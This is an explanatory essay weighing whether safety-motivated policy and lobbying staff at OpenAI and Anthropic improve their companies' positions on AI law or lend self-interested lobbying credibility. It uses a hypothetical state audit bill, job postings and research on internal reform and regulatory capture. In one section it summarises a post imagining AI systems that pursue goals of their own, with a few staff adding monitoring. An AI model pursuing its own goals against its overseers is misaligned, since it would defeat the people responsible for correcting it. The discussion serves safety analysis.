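# Whether safety-motivated policy staff at AI companies advance safety or lend it cover

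## What policy staff at AI companies do and what the dispute is about

Companies that build advanced AI systems employ people to follow, analyse and influence the laws that apply to those systems. Some of these employees took the job because they believe AI could cause severe harm, up to mass deaths, and they hope to move their employer towards better rules. Their supporters argue that AI companies will lobby anyway, and will lobby for better policies if such people work there. Critics answer that investors expect returns, that no company will pay a policy team to promote rules that cost it much, and that employing well-regarded safety advocates mainly makes self-interested lobbying look responsible.

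The dispute is mainly about OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude and was founded by former OpenAI employees. Both companies warn of catastrophic risks from AI, and both lobby. Their policy staff, including lobbyists, research, draft or argue for the company's positions on law and regulation. Safety-motivated staff are those who took or kept the job mainly to reduce severe risks from AI. Outsiders can rarely check whether staff have this motive, and those who do usually have other motives too, such as salary and interest in the work.

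### Three kinds of job

Government affairs is what the industry calls lobbying. In its *Regional State and Local Affairs Lead, Northeast States* posting, Anthropic seeks someone to meet legislators, governors' offices and attorneys general, build coalitions, and report on developments in each state. Applicants need at least ten years of experience in state politics or a similar field. The lead carries out campaigns planned with the head of state affairs and keeps regional work in line with the company's overall positioning. A lobbyist in this post seems to have considerable say over how to argue a position but rather little over what it is. OpenAI also hires people to deal with the outside groups that shape the debate. In its *US External Affairs Associate, Global Affairs* posting, it describes that work as listening and joint design, and also as creating "proof points" that can strengthen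 public trust.

Policy researchers are less directly involved in lobbying. Anthropic's *Legislative Analyst* reads incoming bills, recommends positions to the heads of policy, and drafts model legislation. Anthropic's reason for drafting legislation is that ideas that sound good in conversation often show their faults when written as law. Other research is further removed from lobbying. In March 2026 Anthropic gathered three research teams into an Anthropic Institute, led by co-founder Jack Clark, to study and publicise the effects of powerful AI. A separate Public Policy team under Sarah Heck handles subjects where the company already has defined priorities, including model safety, export controls and energy. An economist at the Institute may never work on a bill, but Anthropic intends the Institute's findings to inform how the whole company acts.

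A third group writes the documents that explain how a company manages danger. One is Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks under which the company publishes a risk report every three to six months. The employee in Anthropic's *Research Operations, External Artifacts* role coordinates dozens of researchers on each report, checks the draft against internal findings and pushes back when a safety argument doesn't hold together, mostly without authority over the people involved. Little of this is lobbying, but it bears on law because Anthropic uses the framework's industry-wide recommendations to guide its public policy work and expects a programme manager for the framework to advise the policy team on regulation.

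US disclosure records miss most policy staff because lobbyists must register, but policy workers who seldom speak to officials need not. Hall and Sun (2026), in *Investing in Political Expertise*, used LinkedIn job titles and the text of job postings to estimate how many people do such work across US companies generally. They found about 167,000 policy workers, excluding compliance roles, and about 13,000 lobbyists, a ratio of roughly 13 to 1. The gap is narrower within the hundred largest firms, which average about 52 policy workers and 18 lobbyists each, probably because one outside lobbyist can serve many clients. Nearly 70% of lobbyists had worked in state or national government, compared with under 2% of policy workers. Hall and Sun had no data on how policy workers spend their time, so the headcounts do not measure effort or influence.

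### From a bill to a company position

Suppose a state senator introduces a bill that would require the developers of the largest AI models to publish a safety plan, pay for an annual independent audit and report serious incidents to the attorney general, with fines for failing to do so. The two companies' job postings suggest roughly how the bill would move through each company. The postings are good evidence of staff members' tasks and reporting lines, but because they are advertisements, they are poor evidence of who wins arguments.

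A lobbyist in the state capital or an analyst at headquarters notices the bill first and decides whether to flag it as a threat, an opportunity or routine business. The analyst then reads the text to see which models count as "largest", who picks the auditor and what makes an incident serious. Other departments raise objections. Lawyers might fear that an audit report will be used as evidence in a lawsuit, and a product team might fear a delayed launch. Safety researchers might reply that the audit is feasible and overdue.

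In OpenAI's *Public Policy Manager, Global Affairs* (2026) posting, the person who turns this into a decision works with legal, product policy, research and safety staff, then sets out the trade-offs and the points on which colleagues disagree. The equivalent task in Anthropic's *Public Policy, Strategic Advisory* posting includes "moderating dissent, calling the question, and closing the loop". Whoever writes the summary has real power, because an executive with ten minutes for the bill will probably choose among the options on the page. An employee who cares about audits can make sure that "support, with a tighter definition of incident" is one of them.

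Hall and Sun describe corporate policy teams as advising management on what to support and oppose, so the employee does not make the decision. The head of policy can reject an analyst's recommendation, and the chief executive can overrule the head of policy. In practice, a determined general counsel can often stop a position too.

The company then sends a letter or stays silent. The letter may support the bill, oppose it, or be a "support if amended" letter, which says the company will back the bill only if legislators make named changes. Drafting the letter gives the analyst a second chance to influence the outcome, since the exact wording of a requested amendment can matter more than the word "support." Lobbyists take the letter to legislators and their aides, learn which changes the sponsor would accept, and report back, after which the company may revise its position. In those meetings,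 a lobbyist can press one objection and drop another, but risks losing their job if they abandon the agreed position altogether.

Safety frameworks follow a more formal route. Under the *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic's experts draft the risk report and colleagues criticise it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether development or release goes ahead. They report their decision to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body outside the ordinary shareholder structure that helps choose the board. If the case for going ahead relies heavily on rivals already posing similar risks, the board and the Trust must approve the report themselves. Staff can report suspected breaches of the policy anonymously, and Anthropic promises to protect them from retaliation.

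An analyst who loses the argument over the audit bill gets little help from that channel, because opposing a bill is not obviously a breach. Anthropic does promise in the same document to "strive to advance" its recommendations for the industry, partly through policy advocacy. When it relies on the argument about rivals, it must also describe what it did to encourage appropriate regulation. The analyst could quote either passage in a memo to an executive, who could still say no.

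### Advancing safety and lending cover

A policy employee advances safety to the extent that they make severe harm from AI less likely than it would have been if the company had hired someone else or left the job unfilled, whichever it would have done. They may do this through law, as when a company drops its objection to audits and the bill passes with audits in it, or through the company's own practice. Winning an internal argument about a bill that was certain to die in committee achieves nothing by this measure, unless the new position carries over to the next bill.

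Cover is the credibility a person's presence gives to conduct they would not endorse, when that credibility makes outside criticism or regulation less effective. Both conditions are necessary. If a respected safety researcher persuades a senator to support an amendment she believes in, she isn't providing cover, even if she turns out to be wrong. Nor is she providing cover if her employer advertises her presence but nobody trusts the company more for it. The definition is harder to apply when an employee's views drift towards the employer's over several years, until he sincerely endorses a weaker position than he once would have. His credibility is then not cover in the strict sense, but a senator who trusts him for his earlier work may be falsely reassured in the same way.

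The same person can advance safety and lend the company cover, because both depend on outsiders' trust. OpenAI's posting for a *Senior Technical Advisor, National Security Policy, Global Affairs* (2026) lists "established trust and credibility" among AI safety and governance researchers as a core requirement. The adviser needs that trust to hear candid views from outside experts and bring them into the company. The same trust makes officials and campaigners more willing to accept what OpenAI tells them, even if no one at OpenAI intends this.

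In the audit bill example, the analyst persuades management to accept the yearly audit. That same week, management decides, over the analyst's objection, to ask the bill's sponsor to remove the fines. When the lobbyist presents both positions together, a committee aide remembers that serious safety people work at the company and assumes there must be a good technical reason for the request about fines. The analyst has advanced safety by winning support for the audit, but has also lent cover to the request to remove the fines. Which effect is larger depends on how much an audit achieves without penalties and whether the aide would have resisted a company with a worse reputation. The analyst's sincerity doesn't settle either question and, if anything, enlarges both effects, because a sincere person argues harder with management and is more easily believed by outsiders.

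Replaceability, meaning how far the outcome would be the same if someone else held the job, further complicates the comparison. People usually raise it to defend joining, on the grounds that someone less careful would otherwise take the post. But a company that screens for credibility will tend to find a credible substitute, so much of the cover would exist anyway. Candidates then differ in how hard they push, which is a reason for stubborn people to apply. If credible candidates are scarce, there is more reason to refuse, because the company cannot easily find the same credibility elsewhere. Outsiders have little evidence of how scarce such candidates are.

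These employees also have a dual loyalty, with duties to their employer and to the public that can conflict. Anthropic comes close to making this conflict part of a job when it asks the programme manager for its scaling policy to find the best balance between reducing catastrophic risks and "staying on the frontier of AI development". Anthropic defends combining the two in its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, arguing that a careful developer that stops while others continue loses its ability to do safety research and leaves the least careful developers to set the pace. If that is right, the two duties coincide more often than they seem to, but if it is wrong, the employee is trading public safety against the employer's market position while being paid by the employer. The size of the job's effects does not alone settle whether it is ethical to hold it.

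### Observations that would tell the two apart

An outsider can look first at whether a company backs binding rules or only voluntary ones. A company gives up little by praising voluntary commitments, because it can rewrite them. Anthropic's earlier scaling policy committed it to bring the risks from its own models down to acceptable levels whatever its rivals did. Anthropic dropped that promise in the third version, which took effect in February 2026, arguing that one company cannot make a whole industry safe. It could not have dropped a requirement set by statute. Anthropic now writes that its recommendations would probably be best applied by third parties governing all the relevant developers, so outsiders can learn more from how it treats particular bills that would create such oversight. The Future of Life Institute's *Lobbying on AI safety regulations* (2025) reports that OpenAI opposed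 California's SB 1047 in 2024, a bill whose requirements included outside evaluations and incident reports. Support for a binding rule can also be self-serving, if the rule burdens smaller competitors more.

Positions that cost the employer money are harder to explain as public relations. Anthropic warned in the filing for its stock market listing that its stance on AI safety could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action", according to *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026). This is some evidence that the company thinks its stance could hurt its business. It is weaker evidence that the stance has done so, because lawyers list risks generously in such filings to protect against later lawsuits, and a reputation for safety can also attract customers and recruits.

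The timing of an endorsement also matters. A company gives something up if it endorses the audit bill while the outcome is still uncertain. Once the sponsor has the votes, endorsing the bill is mostly an adjustment to defeat, and may win the company a say in the details. Hiring is ambiguous too. Curi (2026) reported in *OpenAI expands policy team amid legislative headwinds* that OpenAI enlarged its policy team while bipartisan efforts to regulate AI were intensifying across the country. More staff could mean better advice on those bills or more capacity to resist them.

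The amendments a company requests are probably the most informative of these signs, and they take the most work to interpret. Defining "serious incident" more tightly may leave the duty intact and make it easier to enforce. Letting the developer choose its own auditor, or removing the attorney general's power to sue, can keep every duty in the bill but leave nobody able to enforce it. Companies tend to describe both kinds of amendment as technical, so someone has to compare the bill before and after and check whether a regulator could still act before harm occurs.

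Lastly, staff who have left can describe arguments they won and lost, but they are an uneven sample. Those who left angry have more reason to speak, while those who still own shares or hope to work in the industry again have reasons to keep quiet. Non-disparagement agreements, which forbid criticising the company, can silence others. Anthropic promises in its scaling policy not to use such terms in ways that could discourage people from raising safety concerns publicly, though it is less clear that a complaint about the company's lobbying would count as one.

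### Why a public position is weak evidence about staff

All five observations bear more directly on the company than on its policy employees, because improvements can have causes other than the policy team's work. A chief executive may have favoured audits from the start, or a large customer may have asked for them. Researchers, whom AI companies find hard to replace, can also force a change. Lovely (2026), in *How employees forced OpenAI’s president to back down*, used internal Slack messages to describe one such episode, and Curi (2026), in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*, reported that elite researchers were reshaping both OpenAI and Anthropic.

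Legislators may also face pressure beyond the company's official position. OpenAI's top strategist has promoted a state-by-state approach to AI law under the name "reverse federalism". Meanwhile, OpenAI's president helps fund a super PAC, a political committee that may raise and spend without limit but may not give to candidates. This super PAC is seeking preemption, a federal law that would displace the state laws. *AI lobbying is not about the rules. It is about the venue* (Stan, 2026) compares the two efforts. A policy employee who won every argument about the wording of OpenAI's letters could still have no say over that money.

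The same uncertainty protects staff from some of the blame. A company that asks a senator to remove the fines from a bill might have asked to remove the audit requirement too if it had no safety-motivated employees. The memos that would show whether staff prevented this or nobody objected are usually confidential.

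## How staff can change a company's policy position from inside

People who favour taking these jobs usually argue that employees learn things about the models and the company's plans that outsiders can't. They say employees also write first drafts that busier colleagues approve, and know those colleagues well enough to put a safety argument in terms they care about. They add that if a safety-motivated person turned the job down, someone less worried about catastrophe would take it. They conclude that the company should hold better policy positions if the safety-motivated person joins.

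Because companies keep their internal memos confidential, the best evidence on this reasoning comes from interviews with people who have tried to reform other large organisations from within, including ethics staff at technology companies. Most of those ethics staff worked on products rather than legislation, so their experience is only a partial guide to policy work.

### Access, if it comes early enough

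*Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023), a guide from the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, argues that people who write a company's safety policies often do better work when they have access to the staff and systems those policies cover. For example, the analyst reading the audit bill described earlier can ask the testing team whether an outside auditor could repeat its tests. If the team says yes, the analyst can tell the lawyers that "unworkable" is the wrong word for the letter. A campaigner outside the company might suspect this but couldn't show it.

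To change a company's position, a policy analyst has to hear about the issue before the company settles its view, and ethics staff often don't. For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023) interviewed 25 people, most of them current or former members of responsible-AI teams at technology and consulting firms with roughly 6,000 employees or more. They also spent about 40 hours observing talks, conferences and webinars. Interviewees mostly found their colleagues agreeable, but product teams often consulted them after training a model and shortly before launch, when any serious change meant missing a deadline. One director bristled at the suggestion of consulting the company's fairness team. The researchers also questioned ten product managers from their own networks, and only one of the six who replied had heard of a responsible-AI team at their company.

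Ali and colleagues contacted at least 150 people, but many declined to take part, some because of non-disclosure agreements. The sample may therefore leave out both the worst experiences and some quiet successes.

Policy staff have an advantage here because bills arrive from outside with hearing dates attached and reading them is the analyst's job, so nobody has to remember to invite them. They can still be too late if the chief executive has already told a governor the company's position, or if a trade association has already opposed the bill on its members' behalf. Reorganisations can also take away this access. One intern told Ali and colleagues about having three bosses in three months, which cut the intern off from what earlier teams had learned.

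### Drafting without the power to decide

Staff who write the options memo can influence an executive who has little time and no strong opinion, which is probably the case for most of the bills a large company tracks. They have less influence over a bill that could delay a major launch or expose the company to large fines, because the general counsel and the chief executive will read the memo closely and may have made up their minds already. On such bills, drafting gives staff the most influence over technical details.

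Drafters also learn what their superiors will sign. An analyst who has had two recommendations rejected may write the third so that it passes. If management then adopts it unchanged, anyone counting accepted recommendations would conclude that the analyst's influence had grown.

*Tempered Radicalism and the Politics of Ambivalence and Change* (Meyerson and Scully, 1995) uses the term "tempered radicals" for employees in this position, who are committed both to their organisation and to a cause that may be at odds with its dominant culture. The paper draws on interviews, conversations, archival reports and the researchers' own reflections to document how such people try to make change. The early work used 30 interviews, with people ranging from neurosurgeons to secretaries. From 1995, Meyerson interviewed another 182 people in three companies and 56 professionals who described themselves as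 change agents (Meyerson, 2004). In Meyerson's account, tempered radicals fight small battles, sometimes so quietly that nobody thinks of them as rebels, and slowly make a difference.

This research gives good reason to think that internal reform happens, and some idea of how. It is much weaker evidence of how often reform fails, because it was designed to describe strategies and drew partly on people who already saw themselves as agents of change. Internal reform is also slow, which is a problem for policy work. A state legislature can take a bill from introduction to a final vote within a year, so an employee who spends three years building trust may be too late to influence the company's position on an important bill.

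Ali and colleagues found that their interviewees generally lacked the authority to require a change before launch, so they relied on friendships, sympathetic managers and tact. Before presenting results to a team, one interviewee routinely found out whose personality was influential there. Teams fixed or ignored similar problems depending on who was on them. A small minority of interviewees described a firmer process, in which every product went through an impact assessment at the start and a committee had to approve any "sensitive use". A comparable rule for lobbying might require executives to read the safety team's written view before the company opposed a bill on catastrophic risk, though they could still overrule the team.

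### Arguments that executives accept

Ethics staff often persuade colleagues by changing the words they use. One of Ali and colleagues' interviewees rarely said "fairness" or "ethics" to engineers and offered instead to help them build a better product. This works when the safer choice is at least as good for business, but it works badly when the company wants proof. An intern at a company that made its money from user engagement had to find evidence that the company would lose more by leaving its platform unrestricted than by restricting it. The intern never saw evidence that strong, so the company kept pursuing engagement.

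Metcalf, Moss and boyd (2019), in *Owning Ethics*, found the same pressure across the industry. They did fieldwork and interviewed 17 people at companies with more than 1,000 employees and a base or large office in California. Most had formal responsibility for ethics, and the rest had made it a personal mission. One told them that ethics "never makes you money but ethics can save you a lot of money". The researchers concluded that staff tended to shape their proposals to fit beliefs the industry already held: that talented people can be trusted to judge for themselves, that technical fixes solve social problems, and that the market sets the limits of what a company can do.

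Policy staff can argue that a law would bind competitors too, which product ethics staff usually can't. An executive complained to Metcalf and colleagues that a company puts itself at a disadvantage by following rules that "don't even exist", and a law removes much of that disadvantage. An employee can therefore tell a chief executive who already pays for outside testing that the audit bill would make rivals pay for it as well. The argument is weaker if the company tests less than its rivals do, or if its main worry is a foreign or smaller competitor that the bill doesn't cover.

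Framing a proposal in the company's terms can also change what the employee is asking for. At Silicon Valley ethics events, Metcalf and colleagues routinely heard people present ethics as self-regulation that would stave off government regulation. A policy employee might likewise sell executives a voluntary safety framework as proof to legislators that no law is needed. The company would then have a better framework and a stronger reason to oppose the audit bill. Whether that makes severe harm less likely depends on how well the company sticks to the framework once it becomes expensive.

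Even sympathetic employees doubt that persuasion works when the costs are high. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith left the grant-maker Open Philanthropy in late 2025 to help design the character of Anthropic's models. Carlsmith's essay on the decision, *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, lists advocating the right type of regulation among the good things an AI company is well placed to do. But Carlsmith is wary of any case for joining that depends on Anthropic doing such things at significant cost to its commercial success.

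### Who would take the job instead

On internet forums where people concerned about AI risk discuss careers, supporters of joining AI companies often say that if a safety-minded person declines a job, the company will hire someone less skilled and less concerned. This justifies joining only if the substitute would act differently in the job, not just hold different beliefs. Two lobbyists with opposite opinions about extinction may deliver the same company message to the same senator. And if the runner-up is just as concerned and just as stubborn, the first candidate changes very little by accepting.

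Whether the runner-up would share the successful candidate's worries depends on the post. For a role like OpenAI's technical adviser, several people on the shortlist probably would. For an ordinary state lobbying job, the next candidate is more likely to be a political professional with no particular view about catastrophe. But state lobbyists also seem to have little say over the company's position, so choosing one candidate over the other may make little difference to it, which weakens the argument.

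People also use replaceability to defend harmful work, arguing that it does no extra harm because someone else would have done it. 80,000 Hours considers this a weak argument. A job offer is some evidence that the company expects the chosen candidate to do the work better than the next one would, which is bad if the work is harmful. High salaries and fast hiring suggest that companies are short of talent, so an extra candidate probably means more work gets done. 80,000 Hours adds that replaceability is usually too hard to model to rely on heavily, and that common-sense morality counts against doing harmful work even if others would do it.

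The same reply limits the case for joining. A policy employee who is better than the runner-up for the job will probably be better at all of it, including the letters they disagree with. Carlsmith writes in a footnote that, as a first approximation, a new employee strengthens whatever the institution is already doing. Someone who thinks their employer's lobbying is harmful on balance therefore needs a specific reason to expect their own work to push the other way. Carlsmith thinks some safety researchers at AI companies have such reasons. They are harder to find for a lobbyist, whose main task is to advance the company's agreed position.

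### Being present when dangerous systems arrive

Another argument for joining depends less on this year's legislation. If companies are going to build extremely dangerous systems with or without safety-minded staff, supporters say, it is better to have such people working there. In *Ten people on the inside*, Shlegeris (2025) imagines a careless company in a hurry, with ten employees who take seriously the risk that its AI systems will pursue goals of their own. He concludes that having these ten is much better than having none, although they have little influence. They can act only if letting them work is easier for the company than firing them, so their safety measures must use few resources and must not complicate anyone else's job.

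Several readers thought this too hopeful. One replied that almost every useful measure affects someone else's work. Others warned that the company might restrict information to a small trusted group, or decide that people with these concerns cause trouble and stop hiring them. Shlegeris accepted that at least some of the ten would need more drive and political skill than safety researchers usually have. Shlegeris also exempted Anthropic, which already employs many people who would try to introduce reasonable safety measures, so one more adds less.

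The argument is about technical staff and is less persuasive for policy staff. A researcher can sometimes add monitoring without asking much of another team. Endorsing an audit law commits the whole company to years of work, so it doesn't meet the argument's requirement that a measure demand little of the company. Policy staff could still matter in an emergency, because they know which officials to call and those officials already know them. But they would have to learn of the danger and still hold their original concerns after years of working among people who may not share them.

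80,000 Hours reports that some people it consulted warned against joining AI companies because they feared that social influence, rather than good arguments, would change newcomers' minds. It advises employees to keep friends outside the company, stay in touch with the wider safety community and be ready to quit. Research on other causes partly supports the advice about outside ties. *Embedded Activism to Develop Climate Solutions* (Schifeling, 2025) notes that the concerns of activists inside companies often come from their identities outside work.

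### What 80,000 Hours now advises

80,000 Hours gives the overall recommendation "it's complicated" in its guide to working at leading AI companies, last substantially revised in August 2024. The guide draws on three surveys of people 80,000 Hours regarded as experts. The organization thinks a job at one of these companies is the most useful option for some readers, but warns that some roles might be extremely harmful. The kinds of work it suggests considering include governance research and advocacy. It credits company governance staff with contributing to the US executive order on safe AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. It also warns of a conflict of interest, because these employees help write the rules for their own employer and its competitors.

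80,000 Hours has become more cautious about joining an AI company in order to influence it. An earlier version of its advice, *Should you work at a leading AI company?*, listed the chance to shape a company's approach to governance, security and standards among the main advantages. The current version leaves this out of its list of advantages and says that wanting to influence a company's culture or decisions probably shouldn't be a big reason to join, though it can be a bonus for someone who expects to do good in other ways. A security engineer can easily follow this advice, since protecting a model from theft is useful whatever the engineer's effect on management. But influencing the company's decisions is most of a policy analyst's job, so the advice counts more against policy posts than against most of the others that 80,000 Hours recommends considering.

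80,000 Hours' newer page for people already inside, *What should you do next?*, sounds more urgent. It tells employees of leading AI companies that they have "rare expertise and influence that may disappear soon", and gives three examples from OpenAI. In one, current employees raised concerns about the company's political activities and obtained commitments in response. The other two are about people who left. Jade Leung, once OpenAI's governance lead, is now chief technology officer of the UK government's AI Security Institute, and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former policy researcher, co-wrote the forecast *AI 2027*. These two cases show that a company job can lead to influence elsewhere, but they reveal little about whether policy staff change their company's position while they work there.

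80,000 Hours has a possible bias of its own, which it partly discloses. Its largest funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Coefficient Giving, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, who owns shares in Anthropic and OpenAI.

### The people missing from outside

A safety-minded person who joins an AI company cannot also work for a government, a think tank or a campaign. Carlsmith takes this concern seriously, particularly at Anthropic, where concentrating so many of these people could encourage groupthink, make people in the field less willing to criticise the company and deprive other organisations of talent. Carlsmith joined anyway because the particular job seemed a better fit there than anywhere else. The forum post *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research* goes further and faults 80,000 Hours for advertising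 such jobs in ways that make the companies look more careful than they have been.

The loss is probably greater in policy than in technical research. A safety researcher may need a company's unreleased models and computing power, which few outside employers can match. Bills, hearings and statutes are public, so a policy researcher at a think tank can read them as soon as one at OpenAI can. The outsider can also publish an analysis that the company would dislike. Carlsmith negotiated the freedom to write about AI without approval, except about work done at Anthropic. A policy employee would struggle to get similar terms, because that employee works on the company's position on AI law.

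Supporters can answer that outside pressure often fails too, and that legislators pay attention when a large company says it can accept a bill. Carlsmith argues that a company can help restrain the industry by supporting appropriate regulation and sharing credible evidence of danger, so someone who wants such restraint doesn't have to work outside. The strength of this answer depends on staffing and timing, which vary from year to year. A fifth policy researcher at a small campaign group may add more than a fiftieth at a company, unless the company is about to decide whether to oppose an important bill and the new employee will take part in the decision.

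### A new position or a gentler letter

Suppose the company's lawyers draft a letter opposing the audit bill. The analyst might persuade management that outside audits are feasible. The company would then back the bill on condition that the sponsor narrows the definition of a serious incident, and the lobbyist would stop asking the sponsor to delete the audit section.

In another version, the analyst loses the argument about audits but persuades the company to replace "strongly opposes" with "has significant concerns about" and to add an opening paragraph praising the bill's aims. The analyst may have worked just as hard and may be proud of the result, but the company's position hasn't changed, and its lobbyist still asks for the same deletion.

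The lobbyist's requests are therefore a better guide to the company's position than the tone of the letter. Some changes of wording still matter. If the analyst removes a false claim that no outsider could do the audit, a legislator loses a bad reason to vote against the bill, even though the company still opposes it. The employees whom 80,000 Hours mentions obtained "clarifications and commitments" from OpenAI about its political activity. A clarification may only describe more clearly what the company was already doing, but a commitment changes something if it rules out conduct the company would otherwise have chosen.

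## How staff can make a company's lobbying more credible

By toning down the letter, the analyst may also have made the deletion of the audit requirement more likely. A senator who reads that a company "strongly opposes" the requirement can dismiss the objection as self-interest. A letter that praises the bill's aims, admits the risks and describes practical difficulties with audits is harder to dismiss, especially if the people who wrote it spent years warning about AI before joining the company.

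Critics of safety-motivated people in company policy jobs worry that these staff make the company's lobbying more credible. This can happen even if nobody lies and the staff believe every word they write.

### A trusted person vouches for the company

A legislator who can't judge a technical claim has to judge whoever makes it. Suppose a company says that outside audits are unworkable, and a senator initially gives this a 50% chance of being true. Suppose also, using invented numbers, that the company would object 90% of the time if audits were unworkable and, because it wants to avoid the cost, 80% of the time if they were workable. Its objection should then raise the senator's belief that audits are unworkable only from 50% to about 53%.

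Suppose the company employs well-known safety advocates on its policy team. The senator assumes they would block most false objections, so that the company would object to workable audits only 30% of the time. The same objection now raises the senator's belief that the audits are unworkable to 75%. If the advocates can block false objections, the senator is right to be persuaded, and the staff have made the company's lobbying more honest. If they can't, and the company would still object to workable audits 80% of the time, the increase from 53% to 75% is cover. The senator can't tell which is true without knowing how much influence the advocates had over the letter, and companies don't usually disclose that.

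Trust a company earns in one area can also carry over to another. In a statement on American leadership in AI, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that there are "products we will not build and risks we will not take", even profitable ones. That may well be true, but a company that is careful about its products can still lobby for a weaker law than the public needs.

Carlsmith saw this problem before joining Anthropic, and acknowledged in the essay announcing the move that taking such a job can signal more endorsement than the person intends and so encourage misplaced trust. The essay also says that Carlsmith might well have pushed harder for regulation than Anthropic did. Publishing these reservations helps people who read them, but a busy committee aide probably won't read the essay.

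### Company experts do work that legislators can't afford

Vouching is a form of persuasion, and lobbyists seem to do less persuading than outsiders suppose. *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* (Hall and Deardorff 2006) starts from several facts that the usual theories don't explain well. Lobbyists spend most of their effort on legislators who already agree with them. Public interest groups with no campaign money still get plenty of access. Evidence that donations buy votes is mixed, and the prices look implausibly low. One careful analysis implied that farm groups had bought votes on the 1985 farm bill by raising their contributions by only $180.

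Hall and Deardorff argue that lobbying is mainly a legislative subsidy, a grant of policy information, political intelligence and labour to legislators who already share the lobbyist's aims. The theory assumes that legislators must work to have much influence on policy, that they and their staff have little time, and that they care about several issues at once, some more than others. A subsidy reduces the time and effort they need to work on one of those issues. In economic terms, lobbying changes the legislator's budget line but not the utility function, so the legislator wants the same things as before but can do more about one of them.

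For example, a senator might want to narrow the audit requirement, but drafting an amendment and preparing to defend it would take the senator's staff 40 hours, and they have only ten. A company gives them a draft, a list of likely objections and a technical answer to each. The staff can now finish the work in eight hours, so the senator files the amendment. The company has helped this happen without changing the senator's mind, and possibly without donating any money.

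If Hall and Deardorff are right, a company that wants lighter audits would do better to send its most respected safety expert to a senator who already wants to narrow them than to one who wants strict audits. The expert gives that senator cover with colleagues, who are less likely to attack an amendment that a known safety advocate helped write.

But the theory also supports taking the job. The audit bill's sponsor may have two aides and no engineers. A company employee who gives that office a workable definition of "serious incident" is subsidising the side that wants stronger regulation. Management largely decides which offices employees can help, so the internal arguments described earlier matter here too.

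Hall and Deardorff accept that lobbyists sometimes try to change legislators' preferences, though they think the conditions for it are relatively uncommon. AI may be an exception, because many legislators haven't decided what they think about it. Lobbyists can also keep subsidizing legislators after a bill passes. In *What Happens After the Alarm?* (2008), Hall and Miler applied the model to legislators' oversight of government agencies, which takes a lot of work that lobbyists can help with. A company could, for instance, help a friendly legislator question the agency that writes the audit rules.

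Legislators often ask for expert help. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) points out that policymakers who know they lack expertise turn to those who have it, and that the dominant technology companies supplying it have their own interests. The best evidence on how this works in AI policy comes from *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024). The researchers held 17 interviews in January and February 2024 with experts on AI policy, including a congressional staffer, a former staffer, academics and people at think tanks and advocacy groups. Thirteen were with people in American government, research or civil society, and four were with people in Europe or the UK. The researchers did not approach anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose AI.

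The former staffer recalled a hearing to which a cryptocurrency exchange sent former senior officials who had worked on preventing cybercrime. They gave Congress "genuinely helpful information" mixed with points that suited the company, and the two are hard to tell apart because the expertise is real. The staffer also said companies prefer to argue in the "technical weeds", where they have more data and critics usually lose. A safety researcher on a company's policy team may be the person best able to win those arguments.

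Experts mentioned the influence of technical and social status in seven of the interviews, but in the main example, executives who oppose regulation use that status against it by promoting engineers who supposedly understand AI too well to fear it. An employee who understands AI and does fear it could weaken that argument, if the company lets them speak.

### Voluntary commitments take the place of law

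Agenda-setting came up in 15 of Wei and colleagues' 17 interviews, more than any other route. It covers both the standards companies write for themselves and claims that regulation would hand victory to China. Experts were concerned about Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* and the voluntary commitments the White House announced in 2023. One think tank executive said such announcements "essentially" set the agenda for regulation.

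Safety-motivated staff who write these frameworks can end up presenting them to legislators as proof that no law is needed. A bill's sponsor may also copy a framework into the bill, which then requires little that the company wasn't already doing. The former staffer told Wei and colleagues that large companies may want this because it spares them new compliance costs and forces competitors to adopt the same practices.

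Not every such case is a loss, because a legislature with no framework to copy may pass nothing, or pass a law that nobody can carry out. Wei and colleagues themselves say that self-regulation can often be beneficial. A framework does damage when legislators would have passed a stricter rule without it, but that is difficult to establish for any particular bill.

Some writers doubt that a central regulator would serve the public better. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that lawyers, media companies, the healthcare industry and other groups whose income AI threatens would try to influence it. The paper adds that technology firms have rarely lobbied for rules that keep out competitors. Wei and colleagues' interviews give this claim some support. Only three interviewees discussed companies using AI policy against competitors, while most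 worried that regulation would be too weak or absent. But that worry is also a reason not to rely on promises that a company can rewrite.

Most interviewees did not think companies had already captured American AI policy. Wei and colleagues count a policy as "regulatory capture" only if it results from industry influence and goes against the public interest. The interviewer showed each expert a table of possible mechanisms and asked which mattered most, so the figure of 15 is the number of interviews in which experts treated agenda-setting as important, not the number of bills it changed. The sample was not random, the study excluded influence that might benefit the public, and its categories don't separate safety-motivated staff from other company representatives.

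In a newer study, *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) searched news coverage of large AI events for tactics familiar from the tobacco, pharmaceutical and oil industries. They identified 27 patterns, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight*. News articles can show that a tactic exists, but relying on them is a different weakness, because reporters are more likely to notice a public campaign than an analyst's quiet help with an amendment.

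### Staff say less in public

An employee can also lend cover by staying silent. Someone who published alarming findings before joining a company may publish fewer afterward, perhaps because of legal review, loyalty, or a wish to save influence for a more important argument. Outsiders may take the silence to mean the person has seen the evidence and feels reassured.

The best-documented dispute of this kind involves economists at OpenAI. In December 2025 WIRED reported that the company had become more guarded about publishing research on AI's economic harms, such as lost jobs. Tom Cunningham, who left its economic research team that September, wrote in a farewell message that the team faced a tension between doing serious research and acting as a "de facto advocacy arm", according to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* (2025). At least one other team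 member had also left in recent months. The eWeek article and Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light* both link the two departures to the dispute. The evidence is stronger for Cunningham, because he put his complaint in writing and neither article quotes the other person's reasons.

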